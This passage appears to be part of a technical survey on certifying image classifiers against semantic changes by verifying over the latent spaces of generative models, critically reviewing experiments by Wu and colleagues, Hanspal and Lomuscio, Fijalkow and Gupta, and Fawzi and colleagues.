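The generators are conditional VAEs with eight latent coordinates, one model for each kind of change. Their training images came from programs that changed the brightness, contrast, blur, scale, shear or rotation of MNIST digits, and the brightness, contrast, blur or fog of CIFAR-10 photographs. The MNIST generators have one hidden layer of 200 or 400 ReLUs before the 784 sigmoid outputs, and the largest MNIST classifier has hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The CIFAR-10 generators have 4,096 hidden values and 3,072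 sigmoid outputs, but their classifiers have only two small convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 25 units. GenProve's networks for faces were much larger, but it only had to cover a line segment in the latent space.

The first experiment measured how much the loop helps. For 100 correctly classified images per pair of networks, Wu and colleagues increased the latent radius δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier failed. They compared DeepPoly alone, Marabou with DeepPoly's lines around the sigmoids, and the full loop. The average certified radii for four of the ten pairs were:

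| Change and networks | DeepPoly | With Marabou | With refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shear, smallest MNIST pair | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| Shear, largest MNIST pair | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| Fog, first CIFAR-10 pair | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| Fog, last CIFAR-10 pair | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 |

Across all ten pairs, Marabou's exact treatment of the ReLUs raised the average radius by 25% to 41% over DeepPoly. Refining the sigmoids added another 5% to 13%, which is less than one search step on average. Proofs at the largest certified radius took an average of 1 to 3 minutes with refinement and 8 to 76 seconds without it. On MNIST, the proofs needed an average of only 0.6 to 1.5 rounds of refinement, so the original lines were good enough for many images.

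Refining only where a counterexample arises seems to be the right choice. Wu and colleagues also tried bounding every sigmoid with two or three pieces from the start. With two pieces, the average radius was smaller than with plain lines and Marabou on five of the six MNIST pairs. The extra cases evidently took more time than the added precision saved.

Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, restates the method for any S-shaped function and varies the number of bounds added per round. Starting with 30 and doubling was the only one of six settings that solved all 20 test problems. But each problem used the largest radius already proved for that image. If this setting also produced those proofs in the main experiment, as seems likely, it was certain to solve the same problems again.

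#### What a radius of 0.1 covers

The second experiment fixed the radius and counted the proofs for 100 correctly classified images:

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
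| CIFAR-10 contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that developers could use such figures to find the changes to which a network is most vulnerable. The table supports this only loosely. An image without a proof may have a real counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time, and the counts don't distinguish these cases. The columns also don't compare equal amounts of change, because each kind of change has its own generator, which scales δ differently for each image, as in Wong and Kolter's sets. A radius of 0.1 might allow only a barely visible change in brightness but a larger change in shear.

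All of these radii are small compared with the spread of the codes. The paper doesn't name the norm that defines the region, but its algorithm accepts only linear constraints on the input, so the region is presumably a box. In a box with δ = 0.157, the best MNIST average, each coordinate covers about an eighth of a standard normal distribution, so the box contains about one random eight-coordinate code in 17 million. The share of images covered could be much higher, because shear varies only in strength and the generator might represent it with one coordinate. In that case the box would cover about an eighth of the shears the model can produce.

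The model's training targets all had shear strengths between 0.2 and 1.0, so the centre of the box isn't the original, unsheared image. It is more likely to be a moderately sheared digit, and a small box around it leaves out the weakest and strongest shears. A count of 76 at δ = 0.1 is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier handles the full range of shears.

### How training affects the certificates

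Wu and colleagues also compared four ways of training an MNIST classifier. ERM is ordinary training. IRM looks for features that predict the label equally well in different groups of data. PGD trains on images whose pixels have been changed to cause errors, and MDA trains on images altered by a learned model of shear. The table gives accuracy on the whole test set and the share of 500 correctly classified digits for which the classifier was proved robust to shear.

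| Training | Original digits | Generated shears | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| IRM | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| PGD | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| MDA | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

MDA has by far the best results on shears but does 0.7 percentage points worse on the original digits. It is also the only method that was trained on shears. The last three columns all use generated images, so they can't show whether MDA helps as much with real shears. In Wong and Kolter's lighting experiment, similar training lowered accuracy on real photographs.

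IRM and PGD have nearly the same accuracy on generated shears, but PGD has twice as many proofs at δ = 0.1. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor substitute for verification. But part of the difference may come from the verifier. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that classifiers trained for robustness can have far fewer linear pieces, which would help Marabou finish within the time limit.

The ERM results also differ between experiments. With the same network designs, the earlier experiment certified 76 of 100 digits against shear at δ = 0.1, while this one certified 62.4% of 500. That difference is large for a change of sample alone, so the two experiments may have used separately trained networks. If so, ten-point differences between training methods are weak evidence without repeated runs.

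### A comparison that contains false proofs

To compare the refinement loop with other verifiers, Wu and colleagues tested it on pixel balls around MNIST digits, using classifiers with sigmoids in their hidden layers. They started from PRIMA, which encloses groups of neurons together and is usually more precise than DeepPoly. Adding refinement raised the number of proofs on all four networks, from 52 to 65, 57 to 96, 65 to 75 and 56 to 63.

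The rise from 57 to 96 verified digits appears to be partly wrong. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) reports that at most 92 of the 100 digits could be robust, based on an attack on the same network. If the images and settings match, at least four of the 96 proofs are false. The soundness theorem doesn't rule out programming or rounding errors. The latent experiments started from DeepPoly instead of PRIMA but used the same refinement method, so they are worth checking too. A gradient search inside each certified latent region would take little time compared with the proofs.

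The gain was much smaller on 35 sigmoid problems from the 2021 verification competition. The leading verifier, α-β-CROWN, solved 29. Wu and colleagues ran it first and used refinement only on the problems it did not solve, which brought the total to 30.

The loop has since become part of Marabou. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a refinement module for sigmoid and tanh. The new version can also produce a proof for a separate program to check, which could catch errors like those above, but this option works with only some of Marabou's features.

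Other researchers have improved the initial lines, which could reduce the need for refinement. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) derives the point at which a line of slope α touches the right half of the sigmoid:

x = cosh⁻¹(1/(2α) − 1)

For α = 0.105, this gives x = 2. The slope therefore determines the height of the line, and a verifier can adjust the slope to suit the property. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) covers more functions by choosing a slope first and then calculating the largest gap between the line and the function. A single line can't closely approximate a curve over a wide range, so larger latent regions would probably still need refinement or splitting.

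### Inspecting a counterexample

Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee is only as good as the generator, but argue that a person can inspect the counterexample when a proof fails. The classifier is at fault if it labels a clear 7 as 1, whereas an unreadable smudge is the generator's fault and indicates where it needs more training data. This improves on comparing the two networks with each other, as GenProve does, because a person supplies an independent judgement. However, it works only for real counterexamples, since a proof attempt that runs out of time produces no image to inspect.

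A successful proof also leaves no image to inspect. Suppose real shears have strengths up to 1.0, and the classifier fails above 0.7. If the generator can produce the full range, verification will find a counterexample, and a person will see a readable digit and blame the classifier. If the generator only reaches 0.6, the proof succeeds and the classifier's fault goes unnoticed. So inspection can reveal a classifier's weakness only if the generator can produce the images that trigger it.

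Repeating the process doesn't correct this. Wu and colleagues recommend verifying, debugging and verifying again. Each failure can lead a developer to remove bad images from the generator's output, but none will reveal images that the generator should produce and can't. Narrowing the generator's range will even make the next proof easier.

The paper's conclusion proposes a better safeguard, in which people check the changes the generator has learned as well as the counterexamples, much as industrial verification teams revisit their specifications with product teams. People can check the learned changes after a proof succeeds. For shear, a program can produce digits sheared by known amounts, and a search can measure how close the certified region comes to each one, as Wong and Kolter did for their corruptions. Wu and colleagues offer sample images and Wong and Kolter's theorem as evidence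 that their generators capture the changes, but acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may not hold in practice. Robey's thesis repeats the limitation and the reply unchanged.

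## Attaching the latent space to the classifier's own features

The decoder is usually the largest part of the composed network, and any fault in it weakens the certificate. Hanspal and Lomuscio (CVPR 2023) leave the decoder out of the proof by attaching the latent space to features that the classifier computes partway through. A verifier then only has to analyze the classifier's last few layers.

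### Three objections to a generator placed in front

Their first objection concerns the encoder. Suppose a user chooses a latent region Z to cover a set of real images, such as one face at every angle. The encoding is loose if Z also contains codes of unwanted images, and incomplete if some of the wanted images have codes outside Z.

The second objection is that the generated images may not include the variation under test, in which case verification does not cover it. The encoder may give a face the same code with and without glasses, or the decoder may be too weak to draw the glasses.

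The third is the cost of analyzing the decoder, which had already led GenProve to use boxes and probabilistic bounds.

Hanspal and Lomuscio claim that the design of their method solves the decoder and cost problems. They propose ways to measure the encoder problem but don't claim to solve it.

### From image to features to code

The method splits the classifier f into early layers B, which turn an image into a list of features, and a task head T, which turns the features into a label. It then adds an invertible encoding head H after the early layers, so that the full encoder is E(x) = H(B(x)). A decoder, trained together with H, learns to rebuild the image from the code. Once training is over, the user chooses a region Z in the latent space, and the verifier tries to prove that

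T(H⁻¹(z)) = y for every z in Z

The inverse head turns each code back into features, and the task head labels them. The proof does not involve the early layers or the decoder. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the decoder turns its code into an image for a person to inspect.

The proof extends to real images because H⁻¹ undoes H exactly:

f(x) = T(B(x)) = T(H⁻¹(E(x)))

If the proof succeeds, f gives label y to every real image whose code lies in Z, however bad the decoder is. These images always include the original photograph, because Z is built around its code. This is not guaranteed when a generator is placed in front of the classifier. Images with identical features don't invalidate this guarantee, because the task head gives them the same label.

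*Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* had already removed the generator from the proof in 2021. Its classifier and generator share an encoder, and the rest of the classifier works directly on the latent code, so no inverse is needed. The shared encoder has to be trained for classification, image generation and easy verification at once. An encoding head can instead be added to an already trained classifier, but only if the classifier's features still contain enough information to rebuild the image. The last layers of a classifier often discard too much of this information, and Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge that the classifier may then have to be retrained together with the new parts.

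### Making the head invertible

If H gave two different feature vectors the same code, an approximate inverse would return only one of them. The verifier would check only that one, so an image with the other feature vector could be misclassified despite the proof. H must therefore give different feature vectors different codes, which means it can't reduce the number of dimensions. Splitting the classifier earlier usually gives more features, so the latent space grows and the proof must cover more layers.

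One version of H consists of fully connected layers and invertible activation functions. A fully connected layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and Hanspal and Lomuscio check the matrix's singular values, which measure how much it stretches or shrinks each direction. If a singular value is zero, the layer loses all information about that direction and cannot be inverted. A very small value is also a problem, because if H shrinks a feature by a factor of 100, H⁻¹ magnifies every change in the code by 100.

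The other version uses coupling layers, which are invertible by construction. Such a layer splits the features into two parts, a and b, keeps a unchanged, and scales and shifts b by amounts that depend on a. Standard verifiers don't support this, so the paper makes the scale a fixed vector c and computes the shift with a fully connected layer:

a′ = a, b′ = c·b + Wa + d

To invert it, one reads off a, subtracts Wa + d from b′ and divides the result by c. A single layer was enough for good reconstructions in the experiments.

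Most of the latent spaces come from VAEs, whose codes are random samples. Sampling can't be inverted, so the method defines Z in terms of the mean and spread that the encoder returns.

### Segments, axes and regions

Hanspal and Lomuscio define three kinds of latent set. A segment joins the codes of two images, as in GenProve:

Z = {E(x₁) + α(E(x₂) − E(x₁)) : 0 ≤ α ≤ 1}

The published formula gives α a separate entry for every latent coordinate. Taken literally, the formula defines a box with the two codes at opposite corners, but the text describes a path, so α is presumably a single number.

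An axis varies a coordinate that training has tied to one attribute. For a beard, 0 might mean no beard and 1 a full one. Coordinate i ranges over

[max(l, E(x)ᵢ − ε), min(E(x)ᵢ + ε, u)]

where l and u enclose most of the values that the coordinate takes in the data. This needs only one photograph.

A region is a box around a single code:

Z = {z : |zⱼ − E(x)ⱼ| < ε for every coordinate j}

The paper cites Wong and Kolter's theorems to support the axes and regions, but those theorems concern images produced by a decoder, and this proof bypasses the decoder.

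### Verification rates and times

The experiments used five datasets: CelebA, traffic signs, 3D objects, MNIST, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. A program transformed each traffic sign and blended it into a city scene, and Blender rendered the 3D objects from different distances and angles. The verifier was VeriNet, an open-source tool based on linear programming.

The main comparison used a gender classifier for 64 × 64 faces and 100 segments representing a flip of the head. Hanspal and Lomuscio ran the same queries with three decoders placed in front of the classifier and with encoding heads attached at four depths:

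| Method | Activations in the proof | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny decoder in front | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder in front | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder in front | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | none |
| Encoding head, 32 coordinates | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Encoding head, 64 coordinates | 192 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 s |
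| Encoding head, 192 coordinates | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 s |
| Encoding head, 392 coordinates | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

Leaving out the decoder and early layers saves a lot of computation. On a larger classifier for 128 × 128 faces, proofs took 0.4 to 1.9 seconds with encoding heads and 33 to 35 seconds with the two smaller decoders. With the ResNet-18 decoder, the verifier again produced no proofs. With encoding heads on ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 classifiers, it proved 92 to 96 of 100 segments in under five seconds each.

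The proof rates are harder to compare, because the two methods check different sets. For the same classifier and the same pairs of photographs, the verifier found one counterexample with the 32-coordinate head and 42 with the ResNet-18 decoder. So for at least 41 pairs, the segment passed in feature space even though the verifier found a counterexample among the images decoded between the same two photographs. Poor decoding could explain this, since an image halfway through a head flip may not look clearly male or female. But the ResNet-18 decoder had the best score of the seven on FID, a standard measure of how closely generated images match real ones. Deciding whether the classifier was wrong would require looking at the 42 images.

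The high rates may also have a simpler cause. If the layers left in the proof were all affine, every segment with correctly labelled ends would pass automatically, like a single straight piece in ExactLine. The 32-coordinate head leaves only one layer of 64 activations, so the proof is close to this trivial case. A useful comparison would be the pass rate for segments between two unrelated men or two unrelated women. If 99% of those also pass, the result is weak evidence about head flips in particular.

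The learned latent space may hardly affect the segments at all. When H is affine, as the modified coupling layers are, H⁻¹ turns a latent segment into

B(x₁) + α(B(x₂) − B(x₁))

which is the straight line between the two photographs' features, whatever H has learned. Hanspal and Lomuscio did find that different VAEs made no notable difference to the outcomes.

Training matters much more for axes and regions. In tests with 200 axis queries on clothing and traffic signs, many images kept their label along almost the whole range of the coordinates tied to an attribute, while other coordinates allowed much smaller changes. Some of those other coordinates change the object's class, so the label should change. In larger latent spaces, it was harder to get both good reconstructions and distinct attributes, and a separate detector recognised the intended change less often.

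Verification worked poorly for regions. For latent spaces with 32 coordinates, the largest verified ε was 0.01, and fewer than 10% of the queries succeeded even at that size. If codes follow a standard normal distribution, an interval of ±0.01 around zero contains about 0.8% of them along one coordinate. The paper's sample images of varied faces come from larger boxes, with ε = 0.1 and 0.3. One possible cause of the poor results is the inverse head, which could turn small changes in the code into large changes in the features.

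#### Counterexamples that disappear when decoded

A counterexample here is a code, and because the decoder only approximately inverts the encoder, the classifier may label the decoded image correctly. In the segment tests, 34% of the CelebA counterexamples were still counterexamples after decoding, compared with 85% for traffic signs and 70% for clothing. The CelebA figure probably rests on few cases, because each CelebA experiment produced at most a dozen counterexamples.

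When the verifier's code did not decode to a misclassified image, Hanspal and Lomuscio ran a gradient search from it for a nearby code that did. The search succeeded for every CelebA counterexample and raised the shares for traffic signs and clothing to 92% and 96%. The searches took a median of 3 to 11 steps, compared with 150 to 385 for searches that started elsewhere. The verifier therefore helps find misclassified images even when its own code does not decode to one.

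### Measuring what a latent set captures

To test a segment, Hanspal and Lomuscio take images of an object at several intermediate poses and encode them. For each code E(xᵢ) they find the nearest point pᵢ on the segment and compute

‖E(xᵢ) − pᵢ‖ / √m

where m is the number of latent coordinates. This is the typical error per coordinate. Trained VAEs gave much lower values than an untrained one. Training the encoder and decoder to invert each other lowered them further, as did replacing the straight segment with a path chosen by a network that judges realism.

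Low values don't mean that the certificate covers the intermediate poses. A segment has no thickness, so a real image whose code is even slightly off it is outside the certified set. The exact guarantee for real images may cover only the two photographs at the ends, which could have been checked by running the classifier on them. Covering the poses between them requires a box around the segment. If the typical error is 0.3, the box must extend at least 0.3 in some coordinate, which is 30 times the largest ε that the verifier handled for regions.

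For an axis, the measure is how strongly adding one attribute also activates the coordinates for other attributes. If a face with glasses has 0.9 on the glasses coordinate and the largest value on any other attribute's coordinate is 0.09, the ratio is 0.1. Conditional training brought the ratios down, while ordinary training left them near 1. But the ratio is computed only from the coordinates tied to attributes, so it misses any shift that real glasses cause in the remaining coordinates, which would put photographs with glasses off the axis.

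In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) measured a similar error in pixels. They placed a generator in front of a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could produce. The distribution of distances between the training images and their closest matches shows how much of the training data the generator can reproduce. These distances do not depend on the controller, whereas a distance between codes depends on the classifier's early layers.

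These measures detect missing images. To check for unrealistic ones, *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* had online workers try to tell real chest X-rays from generated ones. They did little better than chance up to ε = 1, but were right more than 70% of the time at ε = 4 and above. However, looking real to an untrained person is a weak test for an X-ray. A separate pneumonia detector classified 85% of generated images correctly at ε = 0.5 and 75% at ε = 2, so wider ranges may include more images that no longer match their label.

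### Does the classifier set its own test?

The early layers determine which images have codes in Z, even though they belong to the classifier under test. Hanspal and Lomuscio anticipate this objection and reply that one can regard B and H together as an independent encoder, and H⁻¹ as a less compute-intensive substitute for a decoder followed by the early layers. On this view, their method has the same structure as one that places a generator before the classifier.

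The structure is the same, but the encoder now shares the classifier's early layers. Suppose those layers work well for faces turned up to 20° and produce scrambled features beyond that. A separately trained decoder could generate a face at 25°, the early layers would scramble its features, and the verifier would find the error. With an encoding head, the scrambled features give the 25° photograph a code far from the segment, so the verifier never checks that photograph and the proof can succeed despite the error. A separately trained encoder would have no particular reason to make the same mistake as the classifier.

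The distance measure is a better answer than the reply. The 25° photograph would be far from the segment, and a user who measured the distance would notice. But users can measure only photographs they already have, and running the classifier on those would reveal the error directly. The gap matters for autonomous driving and flying, the uses Hanspal suggested in an interview with her research group, SAIL (2023), because the early layers have to process whatever the camera records.

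A pixel attack can exploit the same gap by pushing an image's code out of the certified set. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* tested this on pictures of towers with altered brightness. Of 1,000 certified images, 96 were flagged as vulnerable to a pixel attack at ε = 0.5 and 85 at ε = 1.5. The verifier was incomplete, so some of the flagged images may have been safe.

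In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) rely on the classifier even more directly. For each digit, they record which neurons are on and which are off in nearly all of its training images. The input set is every image that follows this pattern. With the loosest patterns, 9,749 of the 10,000 MNIST test images followed the pattern for their own digit, but there were 208 matches with a wrong digit's pattern. Stricter patterns reduced these numbers to 7,815 and 24. If a verifier proves that every image following the pattern for 0 gets the label 0, it has also proved that the classifier mislabels any 6 that follows that pattern. The same can happen with an encoding head if a photograph of another class has a code in Z.

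The counts do give users a way to judge the patterns, because they come from labelled test images. One could do the same for latent regions by encoding held-out photographs of the intended variation and counting how many fall inside. The specification could also come from a different network. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses models trained on images and text to reason about a separate vision network. Such a model also makes errors, but they needn't be the same as those of the network being tested.

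### Features that no image produces

H⁻¹ returns a feature vector for every code in Z, but there may be no image with those features. Suppose the early layers end in ReLUs and produce two features, a and b, neither of which can be negative. Let the encoding head compute

z₁ = a + b, z₂ = a − b

and let the task head give label A when a + 4b − 2 is positive. A photograph with features (3, 1) has the code (4, 2) and a score of 5. A box with ε = 1.5 includes the code (2.5, 3.5), which H⁻¹ turns into the features (3, −0.5). Their score is −1, so the proof fails. But no image can have b = −0.5, and the lowest score in the box for features without negative values is 0.5. Adding the constraint b ≥ 0 to the verification problem would make the proof succeed.

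Impossible features can therefore cause false alarms, but they can't invalidate a successful proof. Removing them all is hard. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) studies when a network can produce nearly every output from some input, but that input need not look like a photograph. Even deciding whether a network can produce every output can take a lot of computation. For a network with d inputs, one layer of m ReLUs and a single output, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives an algorithm whose running time grows as the smaller of 2mᵈ⁻¹ and 2ᵐ⁺¹. It also shows that the problem is essentially as hard as deciding whether the output can ever be positive, which is itself a verification question. An exact check would bring the early layers, and the computation they require, back into the proof.

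Researchers who edit a network's internal features have met the same difficulty. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on natural features but affect the output after an edit. It defines an edited vector as divergent if it lies outside the set of features that real inputs of the intended class produce. The average of two real feature vectors can be divergent, and with an affine encoding head, every segment contains such averages. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) instead moves features along a curved surface fitted to real activations. A verifier could approximate a path along such a surface with short straight pieces.

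A check that takes less computation is to sample codes from Z, apply H⁻¹, and measure how far each result is from the nearest features of a real image. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses this distance as a baseline for detecting unnatural features. Large distances would suggest a false alarm if the proof failed, or that much of the certified set corresponds to no real image if it succeeded.

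## Robustness over everything a generator can produce

Most of the certificates described so far start from a photograph, and proofs for one set of photographs do not cover others. A generator can supply any number of starting points, so a classifier's behavior can be studied across the generator's whole output. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) used this idea to define global robustness in *Verification of Neural Networks*.

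### One generator for each class

They train a separate generator G_c for each class c, such as one for 7s and another for 8s, so the choice of generator fixes the correct label. A classifier f is (ε, δ)-robust if, for every class c and a code z drawn from a standard normal distribution,

P( f(G_c(z′)) = c for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The classifier must correctly label every image generated from the ball of radius ε around a randomly drawn code, except for a share δ of the draws. When ε = 0, this becomes "global correctness", which is accuracy on generated images.

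*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines global robustness over a rectangular box of inputs, without using a generator. For images, most of the inputs in such a box would be noise.

The generator-based definition assumes that the images are varied, that nearly all of them are realistic, and that nearby codes produce slightly altered versions of the same image. Fijalkow and Gupta cite the success of GANs as evidence of variety. To test realism, they showed 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96. For the third assumption, they took a random walk through the latent space, generating an image after each small step. The published sequence shows 16 similar 8s.

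The random walk is weak evidence because the definition covers every code in the ball and random steps rarely find the worst one. In a latent space with 100 coordinates, a random step of length 1 typically moves only about 0.1 in any given direction, including the direction in which the image changes fastest.

The parameter δ also has to allow for both the generator's unreadable images and the classifier's failures. If δ is set to 0.04 because four in a hundred generated digits are unreadable, a classifier that happens to give those digits the intended label can fail on 4% of the readable ones and still meet the specification.

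### What Fijalkow and Gupta could check

In principle, one can estimate δ by drawing random codes, running a verifier on the ball around each, and counting how many balls it verifies. Fijalkow and Gupta calculate that 10,000 codes give a precision of about 0.01. But verifying a single ball took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, so at one minute per ball, 10,000 codes for one class would take about a week. They did not measure global robustness for any classifier.

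Instead, they measured accuracy on generated digits. All eight of their classifiers scored above 99% on the MNIST test set, 97.8% to 99.6% on digits from GANs trained on ordinary MNIST, and 92.8% to 97.7% on digits from GANs trained on rotated, sheared and shifted MNIST. Two GANs trained on separate halves of a larger digit collection gave similar results, so the particular training images seem to matter little compared with the kind of image.

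The paper also describes a search for failures, which started from the code of an 8 and followed the gradient towards the label 3. Within a minute, the search found nearby codes with different labels. The paper describes the resulting images as realistic but doesn't report how many of them still look like 8s to people.

Later methods address the computational burden in other ways. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe when its input is random. The input could in principle be a latent code.

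*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023) uses no verifier. For each generated image, it subtracts the highest wrong score from the correct class's score, multiplies by √(π/2), and counts negative results as zero. It presents the average as a certified lower bound on the mean distance an image must move in pixel space before its label changes. But the formula uses only the scores at the generated image. If a classifier's correct score falls from 1 to 0 at a distance of 0.01 from every generated image, the formula still gives 1.25. The bound can therefore hold only for classifiers whose scores change slowly enough, such as those built by randomized smoothing.

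### A limit on every classifier

Even unlimited computing time would leave a problem if a single generator produces all the classes. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that most generated images then have a nearby generated image with a different label, whatever the classifier. For an image x = G(z), they define two distances:

- **In-distribution robustness**, r_in(x), is the distance from x to the nearest generated image with a different label.
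- **Unconstrained robustness**, r_unc(x), is the distance from x to the nearest image of any kind with a different label.

The unconstrained distance can't be larger than the in-distribution distance, since more images are allowed, but it needn't be much smaller. A classifier that replaces its input with the nearest generated image and then applies f has unconstrained robustness at least half of f's in-distribution robustness.

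The theorem assumes that codes follow a standard normal distribution and that the generator is smooth, meaning that codes a distance t apart give images at most ω(t) apart. If no label covers more than half of the generated images, then for every classifier

P( r_in(x) ≤ ω(t) ) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−t²/2)

The same bound holds for the latent distance t, without any smoothness requirement. At least 83% of codes have a differently labelled code within a distance of t = 2, and at least 98.6% have one within t = 3. These percentages don't depend on the number of latent coordinates d, but the typical length of a code is about √d. A step of 2 is therefore about a fifth of a code's typical length with 100 coordinates, and less than a tenth with 512.

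The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set A of codes has probability Φ(a), then the set of all codes within distance t of A has probability at least Φ(a + t). A grows least when its boundary is flat. To apply this to label i, let A be the set of codes with any other label. The codes with label i that lie within t of A have probability at least Φ(a + t) − Φ(a), and summing over the labels gives the exact form of the theorem. The exponential form is simpler but looser.

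With two equal classes, the best possible boundary is a flat one through the origin. A code's distance from it is the absolute value of a single standard normal coordinate, so about 95% of codes lie within 2 of the boundary. A code may be 10 or 20 from the origin, but little of that distance is perpendicular to the boundary.

The exact form also gives the largest share of codes around which any classifier could keep its label throughout a ball:

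| Latent radius | Two equal classes | Ten equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 37% |
| 1 | 32% | 11% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.01% |

Real classifiers are less robust than the limit allows. Fawzi and colleagues tested several using GANs with 100 latent coordinates. With ten equal classes, a quarter of the latent codes must lie within about 0.16 of a code with a different label. The measured distances were smaller, at 0.06 to 0.07 for photographs of house numbers and 0.025 to 0.036 for CIFAR-10. In pixel space the limit was much looser, at more than ten times the measured in-distribution distances.

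### Restricting the radius or the direction

At radius 2 with ten equal classes, at least 99.5% of the balls contain a genuine change of label, so neither a better verifier nor a better classifier could certify them. The change isn't necessarily an error, because even a perfect classifier has to switch labels somewhere between a 3 and an 8.

One way to avoid this problem is to use a small radius, which makes proofs possible but doesn't guarantee them. At ±0.01, the size of Hanspal and Lomuscio's boxes, the theorem would allow a success rate of about 98% even with ten classes, so their low rate must have another cause.

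The other way is to restrict the direction. With two equal classes and a flat boundary, half of the codes lie within 0.67 of the boundary. But in 100 dimensions, the distance to the boundary is about ten times as great along a typical random direction that leads towards it. A segment can therefore be much longer than the radius of any ball that a verifier could certify around the same code. A direction chosen to change pose or lighting may allow an even longer segment.

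Fixing the class in advance also avoids the theorem's main assumption, because a single label should cover nearly every image from a one-class generator or from a latent ball around one image in a conditional autoencoder. Errors still limit robustness, however. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the images from one class's generator. By the same inequality, at least 37% of that generator's codes lie within distance 2 of a code whose image is mislabelled, and at least 75% lie within distance 3. The classifier therefore can't be (2, δ)-robust in Fijalkow and Gupta's sense for any δ below 0.37.

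In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) instead verify the classifier over a stated share of the whole distribution. They use a flow, an invertible generator whose latent code has as many coordinates as the image has pixel values. They design it so that its most probable images, for example the top 90%, correspond to a ball around the latent origin, with a radius that can be calculated from the percentage. One query can then cover all of those images.

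If that ball contains several classes, the requirement can't be a constant label. The paper's example instead requires the classifier to be confident whenever it answers 0 or 9. But if both answers occur in the ball, any classifier with continuous scores must have a tie where the label changes, so the property fails. The query can still be useful for finding counterexamples, since those found with the flow looked like digits and those found without it were noise.

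#### Where real generators depart from the theorem

The codes of real photographs may not follow the normal distribution used to draw random codes, and the labels may be far from balanced. The smoothness assumption matters only for distances between images, but it is hard to check. Fawzi and colleagues estimated ω by gradient search from 100 random codes. Such a search can miss the largest changes, so their numerical limits in pixel space may be too low.

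Real images also don't come from the generator. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if the generated distribution is within δ of the real one (measured by how far images must move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other), their upper bound on average unconstrained robustness rises by only δ. The result applies to real photographs, but the nearby image that the classifier labels differently may not be one a camera would record.

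### Latent robustness and accuracy

*Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) measures how far an image's latent code can move before real classifiers label the image differently. Its metrics include accuracy on generated and reconstructed images, the average latent distance at which the label changes, and the share of codes for which a search within a fixed distance finds no change of label.

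To find the distance, they first shrink the code from z to z/√(1 + s²), where s is a chosen noise level, and then follow gradients to look for the smallest step that changes the label. They shrink the code because their noise model adds normal noise of size s to a random code and then divides by √(1 + s²), which leaves the distribution of codes unchanged. At s = 0.5, the code shrinks by 10.6%. The search can miss closer failures, so the distances may be overestimates.

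They studied MNIST digits, the gender labels of CelebA faces, and photographs of bedrooms and churches. Each class had its own generative model, with 64 latent coordinates for digits and 511 for the rest. For each dataset, they trained five small classifiers, each in a different way. The table gives the results for faces at s = 0.5. Pixel distance is the root-mean-square change per pixel value. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the largest average latent distance that the isoperimetric inequality allows for a classifier with that accuracy on generated faces.

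| Training | Accuracy, photographs | Accuracy, generated | Pixel distance | Latent distance | Latent limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch only | 95.0% | 95.9% | 0.0037 | 1.32 | 1.76 |
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 98.2% | 0.0041 | 1.55 | 2.10 |
| With altered images | 96.5% | 97.5% | 0.0033 | 1.49 | 1.97 |
| With pixel noise | 96.8% | 97.1% | 0.0143 | 1.45 | 1.91 |
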